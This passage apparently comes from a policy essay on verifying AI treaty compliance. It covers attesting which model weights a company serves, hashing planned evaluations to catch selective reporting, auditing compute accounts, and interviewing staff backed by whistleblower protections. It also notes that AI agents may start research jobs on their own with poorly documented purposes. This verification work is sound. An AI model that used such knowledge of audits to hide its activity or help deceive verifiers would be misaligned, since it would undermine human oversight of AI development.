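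It is hard to establish which weights the chips use to answer a customer's request, because the operator could display the hash of the approved model and run a different one. The verifier needs either an attestation from the chip or a rerun of sampled requests on the approved weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing companies that sell access to language models, sets similar requirements: the audit should add almost no overhead for honest companies, keep the weights confidential, and not accuse an honest server. According to the paper, an Nvidia H100 runs about 20% slower in its secure mode.

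Besides the weights, the commitment would have to include the company's standing instructions to the model, the tools the model can use and the filters around it, because these can all make a tested model behave differently. Companies change these often, so a treaty would have to specify which changes require new tests.

A safety report can be authentic and promptly hashed but still misleading. A developer might run 40 tests for dangerous abilities and write a careful report on only the 25 with reassuring results. The verifier could ask for a hash of the full list of planned tests before testing begins. It could also check the compute account, which records evaluations as a form of internal inference, and ask about tests that used chips but don't appear in the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that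 can withstand deception. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack important features that are standard in more established industries, so they are still well short of the highest level.

### Asking the staff

Some of the people who wrote the records know whether they are true. AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify a company's compute allocation if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, though the group would prefer to have auditors inside the company as well.

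The compute account is a good starting point for interviews because it names an owner for each research job. Inspectors could draw 30 entries after they arrive and question the owners separately the same day about what each job was for, who asked for it and what came of it. The company could use a language model to write a coherent project description, but the employee would have to answer follow-up questions without its help. The company would therefore have to coach the owner of every false entry in advance, and anyone it coached could reveal the deception. The interviews should take place in person, since an employee on a video call could read answers from a screen or be a generated image.

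This works less well for jobs that AI agents start on their own. The owner may honestly know little about these jobs, and the agent's notes are another file the company controls.

If each of 40 people who knew about a violation independently had a 3% chance of speaking out in a given year, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of them did. With five people, the chance would be 14%. The 3% figure is invented, and the real rate depends heavily on what happens to people who talk. The AI Futures Project's suggestion assumes a government that wants to catch the company. Under a treaty, that government may have ordered the violation itself, and witnesses and their families live in its territory. A verifier would need to be able to offer them safety abroad.

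Testimony can be false too. An employee may have a grudge or may have misunderstood a project, and a rival state could invent an anonymous whistleblower and generate e-mails and internal memos to support the story. But the verifier can use a tip without believing it. In the example of ten false stretches among 1,000, a witness who names the right day reduces the search to about 35 stretches. Repeating all of them takes 3.5% of the original run's computing and would expose any forbidden data used that day, provided the developer had sent the hashes on time.
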